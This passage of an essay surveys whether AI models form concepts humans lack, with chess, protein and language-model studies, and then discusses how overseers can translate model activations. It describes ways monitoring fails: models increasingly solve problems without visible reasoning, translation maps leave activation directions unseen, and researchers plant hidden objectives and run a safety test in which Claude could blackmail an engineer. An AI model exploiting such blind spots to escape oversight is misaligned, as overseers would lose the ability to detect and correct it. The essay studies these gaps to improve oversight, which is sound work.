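AlphaZero therefore learned many human chess concepts without any human examples, which limits how much of its knowledge can be unfamiliar to people. But probes show only that the information is present in the network. The positions tested also came mostly from human games, which may seldom require concepts that only AlphaZero has.

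A probe could match a concept well overall even if the network computes something different. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe trained on AlphaZero's network made its largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. They suggest that AlphaZero's network has to account for the capture in advance because its search may stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. Stockfish searches further in such positions, so its score doesn't need to account for captures still to come.

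An unsupervised method found patterns in AlphaZero's later layers that McGrath and colleagues mostly couldn't explain, and some human concepts became harder to detect as AlphaZero grew stronger. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for human concepts were up to 85% accurate in its early layers but only 50–65% accurate in deeper ones. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien, but late layers also have to produce a move, so they may drop information the network no longer uses.

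### Extracting a concept nobody has named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for AlphaZero's own concepts instead of starting from a human list. Their method had five steps:

1. Find positions where two late versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves. The versions differed by 75 points of Elo, the standard rating of playing strength, so these positions were likely to involve concepts that AlphaZero learned late.
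2. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines that it rejected. Look for a vector *v* such that *v · zₜ⁺* ≥ *v · zₜ⁻* at every step *t*, where *zₜ⁺* is the network's activation in the chosen line and *zₜ⁻* its activation in a rejected one. Prefer vectors with few nonzero entries.
3. Collect other positions where the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. These serve as examples of the concept.
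4. Test whether the concept is teachable. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the examples, train it on some of them and test it on the rest.
5. Test whether the concept is new. Try to rebuild *v* from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's own games, then from those in grandmasters' games. Keep the concept only if AlphaZero's directions always give the smaller error, however many directions are used.

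A small example shows how the second step works. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and then (3, 1) in the chosen line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) in a rejected one. The vector (1, 0) fits, because it gives 2 and 3 for the chosen line and 1 and 1 for the other. The vector (0, 1) fails at the second step, where it gives 1 for the chosen line and 2 for the other. (The comparison also needs a minimum margin, or a vector of zeros would always fit.)

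In the teaching test, Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less than those trained on examples of the concept, so the gain didn't come merely from copying a stronger player.

The teaching step removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors, and the novelty step removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. Many of the rejected vectors probably stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Others may have stood for concepts that can't be taught with a few examples, so the remaining vectors are not a representative sample of AlphaZero's concepts.

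The novelty test is also indirect. It shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, using AlphaZero's representations of both. A grandmaster might know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each player first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, but without any explanation or label, before solving new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

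| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the evidence for it would be weaker than with the reported standard error.

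In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near its king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later for two less valuable pieces, a plan that would otherwise lose.

The individual ideas were familiar, but players don't normally combine them in this way. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it, and two of four new ones afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so a person may learn to use a concept before anyone can define it.

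Four grandmasters are enough to show that some of AlphaZero's concepts are learnable, but only if they did learn them. The experiment's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. The players may have learned only to look for stranger moves, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues consider the first explanation less likely for players this experienced. A player could also find AlphaZero's move for a different reason than AlphaZero did, as image networks and people sometimes choose the same odd one out on different grounds. The experiment is moderate evidence that the world's best players can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it provides no evidence about how common such learnable concepts are.

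### Inventing words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will also need new words for machine concepts. A familiar label such as "sentiment" encourages people to assume that the model's concept matches their own, while a new word reminds them that the two may differ. A word is also easier to combine with other words than a long description is. The paper gives the examples of "houseboat" and "courthouse", which we can form because we don't have to describe a house every time.

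To teach a model a new word, they add an entry to its vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. The training data are prompts containing the word, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Let *e* be the word's list of numbers, *x* a prompt, *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Training looks for the *e* that minimises the average of

*L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻),

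where *L* is low when the model favours *y*⁺ over *y*⁻. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In the first tests, researchers mostly taught Gemma, a Google language model, new words for human concepts. One of the words meant variety. When asked repeatedly to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, Gemma usually guessed 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of being right at least once in 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten guesses. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied far more.

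Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained another word to convey a concept in the opposite direction, from the model to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for an answer that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively. When they asked for the opposite, it refused to help with a tiramisu recipe. Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word captured its preferences only partly. People can easily recognize Gemma's preference for effusive answers, so at most they lacked a name for this concept.

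### Can a model explain its new word?

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts and then asked Gemma what each word meant. They checked each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how far each word and each explanation moved Gemma from its usual answers towards the training examples, where 100% means a match.

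| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's replies, usually worked well. But a description can produce the right behaviour without identifying the concept. For example, the description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. Following that instruction produces wrong answers, but it would give a person a poor idea of what the word meant.

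Some synonyms that worked on the models made no obvious sense to people. In an earlier informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. This too is an unnamed concept, since people can understand the link between "lack" and brevity after seeing a few replies.

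A harder concept covered answers that a stronger Gemini model would find more probable than a reference answer. Given a new word for this concept, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it was given five examples instead. The word also worked when combined with words for short answers and for answers containing many numbers. A person could use the word without knowing what the more probable answers had in common. New words might therefore let people ask for even those concepts that people can't learn, though they would be relying on the model to apply the concepts correctly.

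Learned words can also be much weaker than ordinary ones. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a trained word with an English label for reckless behaviour. Before any fine-tuning, the English label multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over its alternative by at least 50. The trained word multiplied them by about 2 to 5 in one model and had no effect in another.

### Protein features without a known label

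Biology offers a different test, because biologists know their list of concepts is incomplete. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how proteins fold and answers questions about what they do. A protein is a chain of small units called residues, and its function depends largely on the shape the chain folds into.

To see which features the model had learned, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal descriptions of proteins, which it uses to answer. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and left 9% of the variance unexplained on new proteins. The researchers compared these features with known annotations for 100,000 proteins. The annotations covered 562 concepts that apply to individual residues, such as binding sites, and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins, such as families and functions.

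Only 13.7% of the features matched a known concept closely enough to be labelled, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detected a particular protein family or a recurring section of a protein from a few of its residues.

The unlabelled features, which are the majority, don't necessarily represent new biology. Some may represent known concepts that the annotations leave out, or mixtures of them. Others may be artifacts of one training run, since two dictionaries trained on the same language model can share fewer than half their features. The unlabelled features are therefore a place to look for unfamiliar concepts, but they aren't yet evidence for any of the three kinds.

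Under a looser standard, which counts a feature as explained once it has a description, there may be no unexplained features left. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 wrote detailed biological descriptions for all 16,384 features in a dictionary for another protein model. But a language model can describe almost any set of examples, so a description doesn't prove that a feature stands for a known concept. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structures, also warns that having a good description is not the same as being interpretable.

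Biologists could settle some cases by running the sorting test with proteins and an unlabelled feature. They could also alter the residues the feature responds to and measure in the laboratory whether the protein's function changes. If they sorted new proteins correctly and the function changed, the feature would be a real biological concept that people could learn.

### Can capability outrun human learning?

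If useful concepts are short summaries, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, people should be able to learn most of a model's unfamiliar concepts. The chess results and the history of Go fit this view. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players improved after AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, broke with traditional strategy. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim wrote in 2025 that nobody yet understood the general concept behind AlphaGo's most famous move, so players can benefit from a program's moves without fully sharing its concepts.

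In protein folding, by contrast, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) notes that AlphaFold predicts structures far better than people can but has not yet given them new intuitions. This may be because people cannot learn what AlphaFold has learned, but there are simpler explanations. The study argues that people adopt a machine's strategy only if they can easily see that it works better and can learn it from one another. AlphaFold gives its users a finished structure without the steps that led to it, whereas Go players can see and copy every move a program makes.

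*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that whether an AI learns concepts people lack will depend on the subject. Even a very capable system may have no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. In physics and mathematics, however, people keep replacing their own concepts with more useful ones, and the essay argues that a more capable system would do the same and would also invent specialised concepts for tasks people have never considered.

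The essay compares the resulting gap to the gap between a modern physicist and people in the year 500. But humanity did eventually learn modern physics, so the comparison is better evidence that some concepts take a very long time to learn than that some can't be learned. AlphaZero's chess concepts are specialised in the essay's sense, and grandmasters seem to have learned some of them quickly. But the grandmasters were already close to AlphaZero's level of understanding, and people might have to learn many intermediate concepts before they could understand those of a system much further ahead.

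A better argument for unlearnable concepts is that a concept can have a simple answer and still depend on a rule too long for anyone to remember. Suppose a feature shows whether a protein will be stable, and the answer depends on 20 yes-or-no properties with no simpler pattern among them. The full rule would have 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, which a large network could store but a person could not. Networks can store more such rules as they grow, while human memory stays the same. How often this happens depends on how many useful patterns have no shorter description, which none of these studies measured.

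To show that a concept is unlearnable, researchers would need evidence that the teaching material was good enough and that people still failed. An AI student can show that the material was good enough. In the study by Schut and colleagues, earlier versions of AlphaZero learned from examples of each concept, but the grandmasters failed to improve on 5 of the 13. They had limited study time and about four test puzzles per concept, so those failures are weak evidence that people cannot learn the concepts. The same players could study the five concepts for longer and play out their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replied. If they still made no progress while the AI student kept improving, the concepts would be much stronger candidates for being unlearnable by people.

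## What does this mean for overseeing models with unfamiliar concepts?

A person who oversees an AI model needs reliable answers to a few questions, such as whether the model suspects a test or knows that its code contains a flaw. They don't need to learn every concept it has. The easiest way to get those answers has been to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but that reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that new models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. As examples, Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6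 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The institute says no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. The main alternatives all translate activations. An overseer can transfer tools from a model people already understand, turn activations into English, or train a separate network to report what information the activations contain.

### What a smaller model's dictionary can't see

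Finding and labelling features takes a lot of work, and developers release new models often, so it would help to reuse tools built for older models. This can work for known concepts. When Chen and colleagues transferred probes between two small language models, the probes were about as accurate as new ones. But a probe detects only the concept it was trained to detect. To find out what else a model represents, an overseer needs a whole dictionary of features, and one transferred from an older model has no features for concepts that only the new model represents.

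Suppose the overseer has a labelled dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, and wants to inspect Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584. An affine map first turns the large model's activation *a* into *Qa* + *b*, where *Q* is a matrix with 2,304 rows and 3,584 columns. The dictionary then computes its feature strengths,

*E*(*Qa* + *b*) + *c*,

before the sparsity rule removes the weak ones. A matrix of this shape must send at least 3,584 − 2,304 = 1,280 independent directions to zero. If *n* is one of them, then *Qn* = 0 and

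*E*(*Q*(*a* + *n*) + *b*) + *c* = *E*(*Qa* + *b*) + *c*.

The large model's activation can move any distance along *n* without changing any feature's strength. Changes along more than a third of its dimensions therefore can't be detected from the features. A larger dictionary for the small model wouldn't help, because the map loses this information.

The directions that the overseer can't see through the map may contain more than noise. Researchers fit the map to predict the small model's activations, so it gives little weight to anything that only the large model computes. The overseer will therefore tend to miss the large model's new concepts.

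A feature can also matter a lot while contributing almost nothing to the variance. Suppose each of the 3,584 dimensions has a variance of 1, and a rare feature is active on one token in 100,000 with a strength of 20. The feature contributes about 20²/100,000 = 0.004 to a total variance of 3,584, or about one part in a million. If the map lost this feature, a score based on explained variance would hardly change, even if the feature determined what the model did whenever it was active.

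### Feature atlases

An atlas is a labelled dictionary that researchers build once and use for many models. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B as their atlas. They ran 500,000 passages through Gemma and a new model, recorded the highest value that each feature and neuron reached in each passage, and fitted a map between the two sets of values. Of the maps they tried, one that allowed only rotations and reflections worked best.

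They could then search the new model by concept. Using the atlas feature for chess terms, they found neurons in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that responded most strongly to commentary on chess games. They estimate that the method makes a new model 10 to 100 times cheaper to interpret. But the method scales every neuron's description to the same length before comparing it with the search, so even a neuron with no real counterpart in the atlas gets a description. An overseer who searched for "deception" would always find a best match, even if it was a poor one.

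Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, keep track of what the atlas misses. Their method has four steps:

1. Train one dictionary of 65,536 features on four models reading the same text, and label the features.
2. Run the four models and a new one on other text.
3. Fit a linear map that predicts the new model's activations from the feature strengths in the original four.
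4. Subtract the prediction, and train a separate dictionary on the remainder, which they call the residual.

To see how much a new model adds, the researchers compared how Mistral and Qwen, both 7-billion-parameter models, each did as one of the original four and as the newcomer. The last two columns of the table show how much the model's prediction loss rose when the atlas's version of its activations replaced the real ones.

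| Model | Variance unexplained, original | Variance unexplained, newcomer | Rise in loss, original | Rise in loss, newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 35% | 59% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 53% | 73% | 0.05 | 1.04 |

A rise of 1.04 means Qwen typically assigned the right next token about 35% of the probability it had before. The other four models' features evidently left out much of what Qwen uses to predict text.

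Wu and Che also planted hidden objectives in both models by adding small sets of weights. One objective was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and another was to argue that the planets move as Ptolemy described. In every run, the top-ranked feature in the residual dictionary corresponded to the planted objective. In a dictionary trained on Mistral alone, the highest-ranked such feature came 12th. Suppressing the top six residual directions while the model wrote cut the rate of planted behaviour from 100% to 0%, though it could also make the answers generic.

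This is good evidence that the part an atlas misses can control behaviour, but weaker evidence that an overseer would find a hidden objective. Wu and Che ranked the features by how much more active they were in answers that showed the objective than in answers that did not. An overseer who didn't already suspect the model of advertising desserts couldn't make this comparison.

The residual can also include concepts that people already have. In Qwen, it included a familiar way of framing politics around public order and emergency powers. Suppressing this reduced law-and-order framing from 100% to 42% of answers on social issues. More seriously, a concept that people lack will look normal if all the models in an atlas share it. Wu and Che acknowledge this limitation for any trait the models have in common.

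A joint dictionary can translate between models more accurately than an affine map. Ognev and colleagues used one to rebuild one model's activations from another's feature strengths, and it did better than the best affine map for all twelve ordered pairs of their four models. But when they added a new model to the frozen dictionary, they could describe it only with features the dictionary already contained.

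### Turning activations into English

A natural language autoencoder needs no list of features, because it describes each activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training works as follows:

1. Another model summarises many passages. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
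2. The verbaliser then writes descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor tries to recover each activation *a* from its description. Call the result *â*.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions for which ‖*a* − *â*‖² is small. The reconstructor learns from the same examples.

Descriptions can give low reconstruction error without being readable or true, so a further penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its original style. For three Claude models, the reconstructor recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations from the finished descriptions, compared with about 30–40% after the first step.

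The descriptions have helped explain some odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The descriptions led researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

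In the first of several checks, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code shared by the verbaliser and reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the recovered variance only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning.

They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. When Claude was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" instead, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two results as a steering vector, and Claude changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

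The descriptions did worse when compared with the original text. They made false claims about it at a substantial rate, which did not fall with training. For example, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more accurate, as were claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens. But these comparisons can't show how accurately the descriptions reflect the model's reasoning.

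### Tests that resemble an audit

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal things an overseer would want to know. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. The same was true for identifying the age of bloggers and the period in which a book was written. The descriptions therefore revealed information that was in the model's activations but missing from its direct answers.

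The descriptions were less useful for explaining mistakes. In another test, a judge used them to decide whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Scores stopped improving after 100 of the 500 training steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about how Qwen would have answered without the hint.

As training continued, descriptions became less likely to mention how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem, even though the reconstruction of its activations kept improving. The training objective may favour details that help rebuild an activation over details that help an overseer. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a verbaliser could satisfy the objective by repeating the original text word for word, which would reveal nothing about how the model had interpreted it.

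The choice of layer also matters. Researchers had trained some copies of Qwen to conceal a secret word. For six of these words, the verbaliser's descriptions revealed the word more reliably when they came from a layer earlier than the one it was trained on. An overseer who looked at only one layer could miss a concept that was easy to read in another.

A verbaliser can also remain useful after its model is lightly retrained. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only in the largest model tested. Describing the difference between the old and new activations revealed most of the secret words, but it did worse than the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more generally.

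### A description can identify an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, criticise the training objective. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but the description could still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "the model thinks this is a test" whenever a prompt had an artificial layout. The reconstructor could learn which activations go with that phrase and rebuild them well, even if the model did not represent whether it was being tested.

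This matters because Anthropic uses the descriptions to look for such suspicions. In one safety test, Claude could have blackmailed an engineer but chose not to. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions were more common in tests than in real use, and less common when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that it could represent the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

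Another editing experiment partly answers the objection. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions. Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering vector may simply have acted like a new instruction. That leaves open whether the original state was a belief. Such descriptions would still be useful to an overseer if they predicted behaviour in new situations.

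The objection is stronger when a concept has no English name. The verbaliser might leave the concept out, and the concept would then be part of the 20–40% of the variance that the reconstructor failed to recover. Or the verbaliser might use the nearest familiar phrase, and the reconstructor might learn to turn that phrase back into the right activation. The phrase would then mislead the overseer even though the reconstruction was excellent.

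Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having another model reward statements it could verify and penalise those it could refute. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they confined it to a short final phase. Such feedback can correct only claims that someone can check.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

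### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu ask whether a network could be trained to report truthfully what another network represents internally. Their main example is a vault that contains a diamond. An AI system called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally even though the forecast footage looks normal.

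The owner therefore trains a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" The training examples are cases where people are confident of the answer. Two kinds of reporter could do well on them: a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

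| What happened | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and left an empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and fooled the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two kinds of case can't distinguish between the reporters, however many examples there are. Adding the third kind would make training penalise the honest reporter, because people would label those cases wrongly.

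Smith and colleagues' stitch between a colour network and a shape network had a similar flaw, because colour and digit always went together. A researcher can expose that false match by putting a 7 on the wrong background, because anyone can see it is still a 7. With the diamond, the cases that would expose a false match are the ones in which people can't see what is true.

The owner could instead favour the simpler of the two reporters. If the predictor has a concept like our own concept of a diamond, direct translation could be simple. But if it represents the vault in terms that people don't use, the translation rules could be long and complicated. Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that simulating a person might then be simpler, because human judgment doesn't become more complex as the predictor improves. A predictor that had learned from human writing might even already contain a model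 of what people believe.

### Can safety depend on natural concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect direct translation to be simple. Whether the diamond is in the vault affects many later observations, such as what the owner will find when they open the door, so a good predictor should have a compact representation of it. The reporter would then only have to find that representation. There is some evidence for this view. Murphy and Brostow transferred steering vectors between language models using a rotation fitted on other words, and AlphaZero developed many human chess concepts without training on human games.

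The overseer also doesn't need a full translation. People may never understand the plan a model used to protect the diamond, but they can still ask whether the diamond is safe. Translation could therefore be useful even if people couldn't understand many of the model's concepts, as long as it gave them correct answers about familiar things.

The case against relying on this is that the evidence mostly concerns named concepts in ordinary situations. A model's concept of "the diamond is safe" might match ours in 999 cases out of 1,000, but a model that searches through many plans for one its overseers will approve may well find the remaining case. The theorem about natural latents doesn't remove this risk, because it doesn't cover a model that predicts better than people do. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore reject a training method if they can describe a plausible way for it to produce a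 human simulator, even if the method might usually work.

Natural concepts are a good reason to attempt translation, but they aren't enough to establish that a particular translation is safe to rely on. Two leading research teams have become less ambitious about understanding models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team describes moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems on which it can measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change in 2026. Overseers will probably have to work with partial translations for now, although neither decision shows that a complete one is impossible.

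### Checks an overseer could run

An overseer should test a translation on concepts that weren't used to fit it. For a carried dictionary, the overseer could remove all text about theft from the fitting data and then check whether the feature for theft still works in the new model.

Chess could provide a harder test for a reporter. Researchers could train a reporter to identify who is winning from AlphaZero's activations, using only positions that an amateur judges correctly. They would then test it on positions where AlphaZero is right and the amateur is wrong. A direct translator would give AlphaZero's answer, while a human simulator would give the amateur's. Success wouldn't prove that the method works elsewhere, but failure would be a good reason not to trust it with harder questions.

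Maps between models should work in both directions, and the overseer should test them with a round trip that starts from the model under inspection. Chen and colleagues' round trip between the two Gemma models lost very little when it started from the smaller model but lost more when it started from the larger one. Testing only from the smaller model would have missed that loss.

An overseer can test whether a label correctly describes what a feature does by changing the feature. Before the change, someone who has seen only the label should predict its effect on prompts where the feature should matter and on prompts where it shouldn't. The overseer should repeat the test with random vectors of the same size. If the predictions were no more accurate for the feature than for the random vectors, the label would be of little use, even if it accurately described the examples that activate the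 feature most strongly.

Finally, the overseer should measure how much the untranslated part of each activation affects the model's behaviour, as well as how much of the variance it accounts for. One way to measure the effect is to remove that part and record how much the model's answer changes. An average could hide a rare but dangerous feature, so the overseer should look most closely at the inputs where the answer changes most.

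To estimate how often this search fails, one team could plant hidden objectives in copies of the model, and a second team could look for them without being told what they are. Some of the objectives should depend on rules that have no name, since a dessert brand is easy to recognise. Even if the second team found all 30 planted objectives, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. The rate could be higher for concepts the model developed by itself, because nobody would have chosen them to be findable.
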